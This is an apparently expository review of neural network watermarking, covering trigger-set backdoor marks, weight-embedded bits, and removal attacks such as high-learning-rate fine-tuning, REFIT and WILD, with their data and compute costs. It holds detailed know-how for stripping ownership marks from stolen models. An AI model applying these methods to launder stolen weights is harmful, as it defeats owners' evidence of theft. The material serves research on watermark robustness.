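# Training data as the limiting cost of removing neural network watermarks

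## How model watermarks work and what removing one requires

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large collection of examples. Collecting and cleaning those examples is expensive, and so is the computation, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Owners of films and recordings have much the same problem, and researchers have borrowed one of their remedies, the watermark. A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner puts into a network to recognise copies of it later.

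A watermark gives a model's owner evidence after someone has copied the model. It can't prevent the copying, but the prospect of that evidence may deter a thief. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) described their work in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* as the first attempt to watermark a neural network.

Watermarks fall into two types, depending on what access the owner needs to check them. The owner can check a black-box watermark by sending inputs to the suspect model and looking at its answers, which is usually all that a public service allows. Checking a white-box watermark requires access to the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate values the network computes to produce an answer. Neither type should affect the model's ordinary performance or appear in a model that someone else trained independently. A watermark should also survive deliberate attempts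 to remove it, a property known as robustness.

### A black-box scheme: abstract pictures with random labels

The best-known black-box scheme comes from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). It trains the model to give fixed wrong answers to particular inputs and uses this behavior, called a backdoor, as a signature. Security researchers had treated backdoors as a danger, which explains the "weakness" in the title.

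Suppose the model sorts photographs into ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. The owner collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the task and assigns each a class at random. In the published set, for example, one swirl of colour received the label "automobile". These images and their labels form the trigger set. The owner trains the network on the ordinary photographs and adds two trigger images to every batch, the group of examples processed at one time. A modern network has far more weights than its task requires, so it has room to memorise 100 arbitrary pairings. The owner can do this from the start of training or add the trigger set to a finished model.

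Before anyone disputes ownership, the owner also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, ideally with a time stamp. The commitment reveals nothing about the images and prevents the owner from changing the set later. Without it, anyone could run someone else's model on unusual images, record the outputs and present the result as a trigger set.

To check a suspect model, the owner opens the envelope in front of a judge. The judge confirms that the labels are wrong, sends the images to the suspect model and counts how many of the preassigned answers it returns. In the ten-class experiment of Adi and colleagues, the marked model returned all of them, while an unmarked model returned 7%, roughly what guessing would produce. The mark did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy, which was 93.42% without it and 93.81% with it. However, the check reveals the secret trigger set, and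 anyone who sees it can retrain the model on those images with different answers, so the basic scheme relies on an honest judge.

Some later schemes make trigger images by adding a visible pattern or random noise to ordinary photographs. Others use pictures from an unrelated domain or images that lie close to the boundary between two classes. A fixed-class watermark assigns the same answer to every trigger image, while a non-fixed-class watermark, such as that of Adi and colleagues, assigns each image its own answer. This difference matters when an attacker has no data.

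### A white-box scheme: bits in the averaged weights

Uchida and colleagues write a string of bits into the weights of one layer of an image network. The layer consists of many filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the picture. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing what the network computes, so the owner reads the bits from the average of the filters, which doesn't depend on their order. In the main experiment the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights each, so the average was a list *w* of 576 numbers.

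The secret is a matrix *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit and one column for each entry of *w*. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies *w* entry by entry with row *j* and adds up the products:

*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

In a toy example, the three averaged weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. A secret row of 1, 2 and −1 gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is negative, so the bit is 0. Another row of 0.5, −1 and 1 gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is positive, so the bit is 1. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) attributes the error-free reading to the random rows being nearly orthogonal, so that the bits hardly interfere with one another.

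The owner writes the bits during training. Training ordinarily lowers a cost *E*₀, which measures mistakes on the task. The scheme adds a second term:

*E*(*w*) = *E*₀(*w*) + λ*E*ᴿ(*w*).

The term *E*ᴿ is large when the sums have the wrong signs for the owner's message and small when they have the right ones, and λ sets how much the term counts relative to the task. Training changes the weights but not the matrix. Adding the term does little harm because many different settings of the weights perform the task about equally well, and the term only steers training towards one that also encodes the message. With a 256-bit message, the network misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. When Uchida and colleagues instead embedded the message by editing the weights after training, they could get every bit right only by letting the test error rise to 10.57%.

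To check this mark, the owner needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief running a private service will not hand over. The model must also have a layer of the expected shape, because the check multiplies that layer's weights by the matrix.

### When a mark counts as removed

An attacker who tries to remove the watermark ends up with a surrogate model. Whether the attempt worked depends on the surrogate's watermark accuracy and its utility. Watermark accuracy is the share of the mark that the owner can still read, measured as the fraction of trigger images that get their preassigned answers or the fraction of bits that match. Utility is how well the surrogate does its real task, usually measured as accuracy on test images not used in training.

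Removing a watermark does not require reducing watermark accuracy to zero, because an unmarked model also matches part of any mark by chance. The owner has to set a decision threshold, the watermark accuracy above which a model counts as a copy. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared eleven watermarking schemes in *SoK* and found that the papers proposing them gave no method for choosing this threshold. They estimated thresholds by testing 100 random keys on 30 unmarked models, allowing a 5% chance of a false accusation. For ten-class models, the threshold was about 15% for Adi and colleagues' scheme and 58% for Uchida and colleagues' scheme.

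The gap between those two figures comes almost entirely from guessing. A hundred guesses among ten classes produce 10 matches on average and more than 15 only about one time in twenty. A hundred coin tosses produce 50 matches on average and more than 58 about as rarely. A watermark accuracy of 55% is therefore strong evidence of copying under the first scheme and no evidence under the second. The threshold also affects how hard removal looks. A court might well want a risk of false accusation much smaller than 5%, which would require a higher threshold and make the attacker's job easier.

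To compare schemes, Lukas and colleagues rescale watermark accuracy so that every threshold equals 50%. For a raw accuracy *x* and a threshold θ, the rescaled value is 1 − 0.5(1 − *x*)/(1 − θ), or zero if that is negative. With a threshold of 15%, a surrogate that matches no trigger images still has a rescaled accuracy of 41%, so a published figure of 45% does not mean that nearly half of the mark survived.

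Researchers use two standards for how much utility the surrogate must keep. Lukas and colleagues allow a loss of at most five percentage points of test accuracy. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of removal with little or no data, requires the surrogate to keep at least 90% of the original accuracy. A hypothetical case shows how the standards differ. A marked model has a test accuracy of 94%, the trigger set holds 100 images and the threshold is 15%. Four attackers each produce a surrogate.

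| Surrogate | Trigger images matched | Rescaled watermark accuracy | Test accuracy | Removed, at most 5 points lost? | Removed, at least 90% kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 76% | 93% | No | No |
| B | 12 | 48% | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 9 | 46% | 86% | No | Yes |
| D | 10 | 47% | 55% | No | No |

Surrogate A works well but still carries the mark, and D has lost the mark along with most of its usefulness. C has lost eight points of accuracy, which is too many for Lukas and colleagues, but it meets the looser standard of Lu and colleagues because it retains 91.5% of the original accuracy. Lu and colleagues defend their standard by noting that their attackers mostly hold about 2% of the training set, whereas the earlier study assumed more than 30%. Allowing for the harder task is reasonable, but it can make attacks with little data look closer to attacks with plenty than they are.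 C passes even though it misclassifies 14% of test images, compared with 6% for the original.

### What the attacker holds

Most removal methods start from the model's weights. Lu and colleagues describe several ways an attacker might get them. The attacker may download a model under a licence that permits research and then use it commercially, or decrypt one from the memory of a device that runs it. An attacker with access only to a model's answers may be able to train a functional replica from them. The attacker knows or suspects that a mark exists but lacks the secret key. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker does not know which scheme the owner used, while Lukas and colleagues assume in their main test that the attacker does.

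Removal also takes computation. Lukas and colleagues set no limit on it and record how long each attack runs, but they do restrict the attacker's data, which comes in four grades.

The most useful data for an attacker is labelled in-distribution data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data together with their correct answers. These need not be the images the owner trained on. For attacks that modify a stolen model, Lukas and colleagues give two thirds of the training set to the owner and one third to the attacker. The next most useful is in-distribution data without labels. The lack of labels is less of a handicap than it may seem, because the stolen model is already a good classifier and the attacker can use it to label the images.

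Transfer data consists of real examples of a different kind, such as photographs of furniture when the model classifies animals. Lukas and colleagues assume that this data comes with its own labels, while Lu and colleagues assume that it is unlabeled and use the stolen model to label it. At the last grade, a data-free attacker has only the model and whatever can be extracted or generated from it.

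Experiments on watermark removal use a few public image collections as stand-ins for private training data. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has the same format and total size but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images. Experiments often use one collection as transfer data for the other.

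Stanford modelled its STL-10 image dataset on CIFAR-10 but used larger images (96 × 96 pixels). Academic Torrents' *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset* lists 500 labelled training images in each of ten classes and another 100,000 unlabelled images from a broader mix of animals and vehicles. Nine of the ten classes are also in CIFAR-10 (STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs), so STL-10 is a close substitute for anyone who lacks CIFAR-10.

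ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10. The version in common use has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, according to the ImageNet challenge page. Percentages of a training set hide this difference, since 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 small images and 2% of ImageNet is more than 25,000.

An attacker needs several resources to remove a watermark, but usually only one is scarce enough to matter. The limiting cost of a removal is the resource whose shortage stops it or spoils the result, so that more of any other resource does not help. Suppose an attacker has stolen weights, 50 photographs and one rented processor, and produces a surrogate model that loses the watermark but also 20 points of accuracy. If a hundred more processors would not improve the surrogate, but 5,000 more photographs would bring it within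 five points of the original, then data is the limiting cost and the owner gains by keeping the training set private. If the attacker could do equally well with public photographs, or with none, keeping the training set secret would not protect the watermark, however much processor time the attack took.

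## Why data, and not only computation, can limit removal

Watermarking theorists usually treat computation as the attacker's scarce resource. Adi and colleagues formally define an unremovable watermark against an attacker with limited time but unlimited data. They mention limiting data instead but don't pursue it. Their choice matters because a private training set can protect a watermark only if an attacker may lack data.

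### The unremovability game

Cryptographers often define security as a game, and call a system secure if an attacker almost never wins. In the game of Adi and colleagues, the owner trains a model *M*, draws a secret key and uses it to produce a marked model *M̂*. The secret key contains the trigger set, and a matching public key contains only the commitments to it. The attacker receives *M̂*, the public key and access to an oracle, a hypothetical source of labelled data that returns the correct label for any input. The attacker wins by returning a model that is about as accurate as *M* but fails the owner's check. A watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning, where "efficient" means running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

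The accuracy condition rules out an attacker who removes the mark by returning a useless model. It does not rule out one who discards *M̂*, asks the oracle for many labels and trains a new model. That model is accurate, and it fails the owner's check because it was never trained on the trigger set. No watermark can prevent this, since the attacker doesn't use the marked weights. The rules as worded allow this attack because ordinary training is an efficient algorithm that uses the same oracle. If the definition counted this as removal, every watermark would be removable.

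Adi and colleagues address this problem with a property they call persistency. Suppose an algorithm *A* takes the marked model and, in time *t*, returns an accurate model that gives the correct answers on the trigger inputs and so has lost the mark. The mark is persistent if *A* also returns an accurate model in time *t* when it starts from any other model *N*, including a network with random weights. An attacker who removes a persistent mark therefore gains nothing from the stolen weights and is in effect training from scratch.

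Suppose training a classifier takes 100 hours and a method could remove its watermark in five. If the watermark is persistent, the same method must also turn random weights into a good classifier in five hours. If nobody can train a good classifier that fast, no such method can exist.

Adi and colleagues prove by contradiction that a persistent mark is unremovable. They assume that no algorithm can produce an accurate model in some time *t* much shorter than ordinary training, and then suppose that an attacker removes the mark in about that time. To show that the public key doesn't help the attacker, they replace the key's commitments, one by one, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because commitments hide their contents, no replacement noticeably changes the result, and the attacker still succeeds with a key that has nothing to do with the mark. By persistency, the same attacker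 could then start from a worthless model and reach an accurate one in about time *t*, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem depends on persistency, which Adi and colleagues assume but do not prove for any real network. In their experiments, models marked from the start of training kept the mark after further training with as many examples and passes over the data as the original training had used. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) later removed marks of the same kind by further training, typically within 20 passes, whereas Adi and colleagues had trained their small-image models for 60. That result counts against persistency only if 20 passes are too few to train an equally good model from scratch.

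### Limiting time or limiting data

Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's computing time because cryptographers normally do so, and because the cryptographic tools in their scheme are secure only against attackers with bounded running time. They mention that one could instead assume an attacker with unlimited computing power but restricted access to correct labels, or combine the two limits.

A limit on the attacker's time guarantees that removing the mark takes nearly as long as training the model, but not that either takes long. It also gives the owner no reason to keep the training data private, because the attacker in the game can already get a correct label for any input and needs only the time to request it.

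Adi and colleagues don't work out the version with limited data, but their argument seems to carry over if the time *t* is replaced with a number of labelled examples, *n*. Suppose *n* examples are too few to train an accurate model. Suppose also that the mark is persistent in the matching sense, so that any method that removes it with *n* examples could also build a good model from junk with *n* examples. Then no amount of computation removes the mark with that much data, and the guarantee would not weaken as processors became cheaper. The step about the public key still works, because the scheme's commitments hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

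It would have a different weakness, though, because the restriction applies to the oracle and the attacker can get labels from the stolen model instead. Lukas and colleagues found that predicted labels can replace true ones in removal, but that images of the right kind are crucial. A useful limit must therefore apply to the examples themselves, labeled or not. An owner can keep a particular set of photographs private but cannot control how many similar ones exist elsewhere.

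Lukas and colleagues come close to this alternative in their experiments, which limit the attacker's data but not the computation. They cap the number of correct labels because someone with more of them could train a model and would not need to steal one.

### What computation costs

Lukas and colleagues also priced the computation. Training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet took about 100 hours on a single rented graphics processor at $0.43 an hour, or $43. Transfer learning starts from a model already trained for another task and trains it further, in this case on images that the marked model has labelled. It removed most of the marks they tested and took 23 hours, at a cost of about $10. They concluded that the cost of computation was almost insignificant, and added that no theory guarantees that an attacker's learning problem will be hard.

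At 2021 prices, a perfectly persistent watermark on an image classifier would have raised the cost of removal from $10 to about $43. That difference would deter hardly anyone willing to steal a commercial model. But the $43 covers only processor time, not the cost of obtaining the 1.28 million labelled training images.

The largest language models cost much more to train. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. If removing a watermark from such a model took as long as training it, very few attackers could afford it. The cost falls steeply with size, however. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a language model with 3.8 billion weights from scratch in 43 hours for that price. So the argument from cheap computation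 still holds for small language models, but almost no one can afford to train a frontier model from scratch.

High training costs mainly make a model more attractive to steal. They don't by themselves make its watermark expensive to remove, because a thief who has copied the weights has already avoided the cost of training. Removal costs a comparable amount only if the watermark is persistent.

### The data-rich and the data-poor attacker

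Chen and colleagues start from the dilemma that people with enough data to train a good model have little reason to risk stealing one, while those with little data have a strong reason to steal but struggle to remove the watermark without degrading the model. If both claims were true, a watermark would be safe from everyone who might want to remove it.

How much data is enough varies widely from task to task. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on parts of three training sets. The third consisted of 500 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The last row gives the accuracy of a model trained on the whole set and watermarked with abstract pictures, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

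| Share of the training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.4% | 56.7% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 62.2% | 47.8% |
| 40% | 90.5% | 65.4% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| 80% | 93.0% | 71.7% | not tested |
| Whole set, marked model | 93.6% | 73.4% | 60.0% |

On CIFAR-10, 30% of the data is enough to come within five points of the marked model's accuracy, the largest drop that Lukas and colleagues allow. An attacker with a third of the training set, as in their experiments on modifying stolen models, could therefore train a model that accurate without stealing one, although they used a different network, so the figures need not match. By the looser standard of Lu and colleagues, even 20% is enough. Half the data falls just short of the five-point standard on CIFAR-100, and about a point and a half short on ImageNet32. An owner therefore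 learns much less from an attack that succeeds with a third of the data on CIFAR-10 than from one that does so on the other two tasks.

A model's owner should worry about attackers who have enough data to remove the watermark from a stolen model but too little to train an acceptable model from scratch. These attackers need to steal a model because they can't train their own, and they can hide the theft. If removing the watermark takes at least as much data as training, no attacker is in this position and the dilemma holds. This condition is persistency, measured in training examples instead of hours of computation. Each removal method that works with less data extends the threat to attackers who previously had too little data to remove the watermark.

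The second half of the dilemma also depends on what one compares the cleaned model with. With 20% of CIFAR-100, the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' method lowered a marked model's accuracy by about five points, which is a real loss. But a thief only needs to do better than an honest competitor with the same data, who would reach 56.7%, about twelve points below the cleaned model.

Comparing a stolen model with one trained from scratch can also overstate what the thief gains. On the 5,000 labelled images of STL-10, a network that started from random weights reached 66% accuracy, while one that started from a watermarked ImageNet32 model reached about 92% when Chen and colleagues did not require the watermark to be removed. Most of that gain may be available without theft, since several platforms share trained models free of charge, as Lukas and colleagues point out. The benefit of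 stealing a model is therefore only the improvement it gives over starting from a free one.

The first half of the dilemma depends on the assumption that anyone with the data can afford the training. That was reasonable when training cost $43. It is false for a group that has collected text on the scale of the web but doesn't have hundreds of millions of dollars for processors. Such a group has good reason to steal a large language model and may also have suitable data for removing its watermark. The dilemma doesn't protect the owner from this group, and keeping the training set private would help only if it contained something the group's own collection lacked.

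An attacker with little of the owner's data may still have plenty of other data. Chen and colleagues note that unlabelled images are easy to collect from the internet in almost any quantity. This attacker faces the dilemma only if such images are poor substitutes for the owner's.

### Finding the limiting resource

To find out which resource limits a removal, one can hold computation fixed and vary the attacker's data, then hold data fixed and vary computation, measuring watermark accuracy and utility in each run. If removal succeeds with more data but not with more computation, data is the limiting resource. If more of either is enough, the attacker will buy whichever is cheaper. If neither helps, the obstacle is probably the method itself, which may be unable to reach the part of the model where the owner put the watermark.

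Holding computation fixed takes some care because researchers commonly count training in passes over the data, and a pass over a larger set takes more computation. Twenty passes over 10,000 images process 200,000 training examples, while twenty passes over 40,000 images process 800,000, so the computation quadruples along with the data. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training until accuracy on the training images stops improving. Further training would probably help little after that point, so differences in results between their smaller and larger data sets mostly reflect the amount of data.

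Each amount of data also needs its own baseline, a model trained from scratch on the same examples. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether an attacker has removed the watermark from a stolen model or has in effect trained a new one.

A test of whether data limits removal has to vary the kind of data as well as the amount. Lukas and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of kind with two attacks that train a new network from scratch on the marked model's answers. One attack used images of the right kind, and the other used a larger collection of other photographs. The second took considerably longer, yet on CIFAR-10 it left almost all the marks in place, while the first removed most of them.

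## Fine-tuning with part of the training data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Businesses routinely do it to adapt a model to their needs. It is also the simplest way to attack a watermark, because the attacker needs only the stolen weights and some examples without the trigger images. For several years researchers thought this attack didn't work.

### Why further training erases a mark

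A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually gets worse at the first, because the new training changes weights that the first task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model with a black-box watermark has learned both to classify ordinary photographs and to give preassigned answers to trigger images. Further training on photographs corrects only its mistakes on photographs, so as the weights change, the model gives fewer of the preassigned answers and the watermark weakens.

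Fine-tuning can remove most of a watermark without changing the weights much. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023), it did so after moving the weights by 14% of their overall size, and ordinary accuracy stayed high. A move of 3% was enough in the direction most damaging to the watermark.

Adi and colleagues' watermarks, added from the start of training, had nevertheless survived fine-tuning, both of the last layer alone and of the whole network. They survived because the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, was low during fine-tuning. Training usually starts with a high rate and ends with a low one. Adi and colleagues started at 0.1, finished at 0.001 and used the final rate for their fine-tuning tests.

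Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20% of the training images and raised the learning rate in steps. Rates around 0.001 had almost no effect. At higher rates, each increase temporarily lowered accuracy on ordinary images, while watermark accuracy kept falling. With 80% of the training set and a higher learning rate, they removed every kind of watermark they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the resulting models were slightly more accurate than the watermarked ones. The fine-tuning methods used in earlier studies left watermark accuracy above 95%.

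In *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022), most marks weakened clearly when the learning rate for fine-tuning rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and accuracy on the real task recovered. Even so, low rates remained common in tests of new marks. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) used 0.0001 and 0.001, and *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports a white-box mark that stayed fully readable at 0.001. Such results suggest that a mark will survive a customer's light fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence that it will survive an attacker who is willing to change the weights more.

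### REFIT's two additions

A higher learning rate removes the watermark but also reduces the model's accuracy on its real task. An attacker with 80% of the training set can restore that accuracy, but one with 20% can't restore it completely, which is why plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-100. REFIT, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds two techniques to reduce this loss.

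The first is elastic weight consolidation, which researchers originally developed so that a network could learn new tasks without losing old ones. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that matter most to what the network already does:

*L*(θ) = *L*₀(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − *s*ᵢ)².

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary cost of mistakes on the attacker's examples, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *s*ᵢ is its value in the stolen model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor *F*ᵢ is an entry of the Fisher information matrix and measures how sensitive the model's answers are to that weight:

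*F*ᵢ = E[(∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*)/∂θᵢ)²].

Here, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the stolen model assigns to answer *y* for image *x*. E averages over images and over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. A weight has a large *F* if changing it slightly changes those probabilities a lot.

If λ is 2 and two weights each move by 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for a weight with *F* = 0.8 and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for one with *F* = 0.01. Training will therefore move the second weight much more freely.

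The average should run over the original training data, which the attacker doesn't have, so Chen and colleagues use the attacker's own examples instead. This gives a rougher estimate, but because those examples contain no trigger images, weights that serve only the watermark get a small *F* and remain free to change, which makes the watermark easier to remove. On CIFAR-100, an estimate from just 100 draws raised the surrogate's accuracy by about one percentage point. With 20% of the training set, the penalty typically recovered nearly one point on CIFAR-10 and up to three on CIFAR-100.

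REFIT also adds unlabelled images from other sources. The attacker labels them with the stolen model and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. Many of these labels are wrong, since a model trained only to classify animals will label a chair as an animal. But the labels still reflect how the stolen model behaves on a wide range of images, so training on them keeps the surrogate's behaviour similar. The watermark carries over less, because the added images include no trigger images. Chen and colleagues keep only the model's top label for each image because they found that using its full probabilities tended to preserve more of the watermark.

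The outside images help most on the classes where the surrogate is least accurate. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with 20% of the training set, accuracy on the five worst classes averaged 39% after plain fine-tuning, 42% with the weight penalty and 51% with outside images. As few as 5,000 outside images made a considerable difference on CIFAR-100, and adding more helped further.

### What each share of the data buys

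Chen and colleagues' hardest task was the 500-class half of ImageNet32. The owner's training set had about 640,000 images, so each 10% is roughly 64,000. The outside images came from the other 500 classes, which the model had not been trained to recognize. The watermark was the word "TEST" printed across images that the model assigned to a fixed class. The watermarked model's test accuracy was 60.26%.

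| Share of training set | New model from scratch | Plain fine-tuning | REFIT | Points lost by REFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.37% | 5.89 |
| 10% | 36.06% | 51.05% | 56.81% | 3.45 |
| 20% | 42.53% | 54.76% | 58.75% | 1.51 |
| 30% | 47.83% | 56.87% | 59.40% | 0.86 |
| 40% | 51.70% | 57.82% | 59.71% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 53.58% | 58.76% | 60.02% | 0.24 |

In every REFIT row, watermark accuracy was below the 3% decision threshold that Chen and colleagues set for this task after testing unmarked models. The attacker's data therefore affected how good the surrogate was, but not whether the watermark was removed.

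The first 10% of the training set added 2.4 points over outside images alone, and the next 10% added 1.9. Going from 20% to 50% required about 190,000 more labelled images and added only 1.3 points. Training had already levelled off, so more processor time would probably not have closed the gap in the upper rows. Data was the limiting factor there, but adding more helped little beyond about a fifth of the training set.

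REFIT's additions also reduced the amount of private data the attacker needed. With 10% of the training set, REFIT did as well as plain fine-tuning with 30%, and with 20% it did as well as plain fine-tuning with 50%. Outside images alone did nearly as well as plain fine-tuning with 20%, which requires about 128,000 labelled photographs.

The stolen weights were even more valuable. An honest competitor training from scratch on half the training set would reach 53.58%, which is below what the thief gets with none of it. A network with random starting weights reached only 21.77% when it trained on the outside pictures with the stolen model's labels, so the pictures couldn't have supplied the thief's result by themselves. They kept the surrogate from losing what the stolen weights already contained.

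These figures somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do, because Chen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest test accuracy after a successful removal. A real attacker doesn't have the trigger set and can't tell when the watermark is gone, so the safe course is to change the weights more than necessary and accept a larger loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that one cautious starting learning rate worked relatively well in all their experiments.

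### Outside images alone

Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that an attacker with no in-distribution data can come within 1% of the marked model on both CIFAR tasks. The next table gives test accuracy before and after removal, using the better of two outside collections for the CIFAR tasks.

| Trigger images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
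| Photographs with printed text | 93.23% → 92.53% | 73.83% → 70.75% | 60.26% → 54.37% |
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 93.63% → 90.48% | 73.37% → 66.79% | 60.04% → 51.68% |
| Training photographs with wrong labels | 93.49% → 93.22% | 74.95% → 73.41% | 58.31% → 52.76% |
| Photographs altered to lie near a class boundary | 93.31% → 91.60% | 73.14% → 69.92% | 59.60% → 50.22% |

Two of the four watermarks on CIFAR-10 meet the claim and none on CIFAR-100 does, though one comes within about 1.5 points. Removing the abstract-image watermark of Adi and colleagues lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100. Under the five-point standard of Lukas and colleagues, outside images were enough to remove the watermark in seven of the eight CIFAR cases and in none of the ImageNet32 cases. Under the looser standard of Lu and colleagues, they would be enough in two of the four ImageNet32 cases, each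 within the limit by less than a point.

The CIFAR-10 results also depend on which outside images the attacker has. The two collections were ImageNet32 and the unlabelled part of STL-10, whose classes overlap much more with CIFAR-10's. After removal of the boundary mark, accuracy was 91.60% with STL-10 images and 85.68% with ImageNet32 images. Finding good public substitutes matters much less when the attacker also has a small part of the real training set. With 20% of it, the choice of collection changed accuracy for that mark by less than half a percentage point.

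Removing a watermark is easier when the attacker wants the model for a different task. When Chen and colleagues adapted an ImageNet32 model with the printed-text mark to STL-10, it reached 92.95% accuracy without any attempt to remove the mark. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate high enough to remove the mark gave 88.89%, while REFIT removed it without lowering accuracy, at 93.31%. Adi and colleagues had earlier adapted a CIFAR-10 model to STL-10 at their low learning rate. When they put the original output layer back, the model still gave 72% of the trigger answers.

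### WILD: training on imitation triggers

In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) objected that an earlier version of REFIT burdened the attacker by requiring large outside datasets and depended too heavily on a well-chosen learning rate. Their alternative, WILD, uses only part of the training set and tries to imitate the trigger.

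WILD relies on the fact that many triggers cover part of a normal picture. The attacker doesn't know what the real trigger looks like, but can cover random rectangles of the available photographs with noise and keep the correct labels. Fine-tuning on these copies trains the model to recognise a dog even when something hides part of it, which should make the model respond less to a sticker that the owner added as a trigger in the corner.

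Liu and colleagues found that covering parts of the images was insufficient by itself, so they added a second step called feature alignment. Before an image network chooses a class, its last convolutional layer produces a list of numbers, or features, that describe the picture. WILD penalises any difference between the features of clean photographs and those of the covered copies:

*L* = *L*ₐ + β*D*(*G*(clean), *G*(covered)).

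*L*ₐ is the loss on the covered copies, *G* produces the features, *D* measures the distance between the two sets of features, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that a trigger works by producing very strong features that outweigh those of the real object. If covering part of a picture hardly changes the features, a trigger would have less effect.

Liu and colleagues tried three distance measures, with 10%, 20% and 40% of the training data. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the share of trigger images that still got the owner's answer.

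| Share of training set | Square in the corner | Noise over the image | Abstract pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | 91.31% / 99% | 90.64% / 100% | 91.69% / 100% |
| 10% | 88.71% / 48% | 89.58% / 0.4% | 87.32% / 18% |
| 20% | 89.81% / 8% | 90.46% / 1% | 88.93% / 16% |
| 40% | 90.87% / 9% | 90.62% / 0.6% | 89.67% / 12% |

With 20% of the data, WILD removed most of every mark and lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.8 points. With 10%, it was unreliable. The corner-square mark kept 48% of its answers in the version shown and 97% in another. The third version removed the mark but lowered accuracy by five points.

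Watermarks made of abstract pictures were the hardest to remove, probably because the pictures aren't based on ordinary photographs that the model could recognise. It is unclear whether 16% counts as removal, because Liu and colleagues didn't test unmarked models. Lukas and colleagues put the threshold for random labels at about 15%, but Liu and colleagues gave all their abstract pictures the same label, which an unmarked model could assign to many of them or almost none.

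In Liu and colleagues' comparison, REFIT with 20% of the data removed the corner square only at a learning rate that lowered accuracy to 87.02%, nearly three points below WILD. At the lowest rate they tried, 96% of the square remained. This is some evidence that WILD is less sensitive to the learning rate, but Liu and colleagues ran REFIT with their own training algorithm, so Chen and colleagues' learning rates don't carry over. Some of the results are also erratic. With 10% of the data, REFIT left only 2% of the square at that same lowest rate, so chance differences between runs may account for part of the gap between the two methods.

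### Marks built to survive fine-tuning

Gan and colleagues responded by changing how the owner embeds the mark. At each step of training, their method looks for the small change to the weights that would damage the mark most, and then adjusts the model so that the mark would survive that change:

min over θ of [*L*(θ; photographs) + α max over δ of *L*(θ + δ; triggers)].

Here α sets how much the watermark counts, and δ is a limited change to the model's weights. The aim is for every accurate model near the watermarked one to carry the watermark too.

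Gan and colleagues tested their method against an attacker with 20% of the training data and a deliberately high learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a printed-text mark kept 97% of its answers after fine-tuning, compared with 57% for the same mark embedded in the ordinary way. A mark made of house-number photographs kept 96%, compared with 19% for ordinary embedding. The protection was weaker on a 100-class part of ImageNet, where the text mark kept 58% and lowered the model's accuracy by about two and a half points. They concede that their method assumes a limit on how far the weights move, while a real attacker only has to keep the model accurate.

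The certified watermark of 2022 did worse under the same attack. In tests by Gan and colleagues, its text mark kept 27%, less than the unprotected version. Its training adds random noise to the weights, and its guarantee covers any change to them below a certain size. The guarantee may well hold within that limit, but the attacker can make larger changes.

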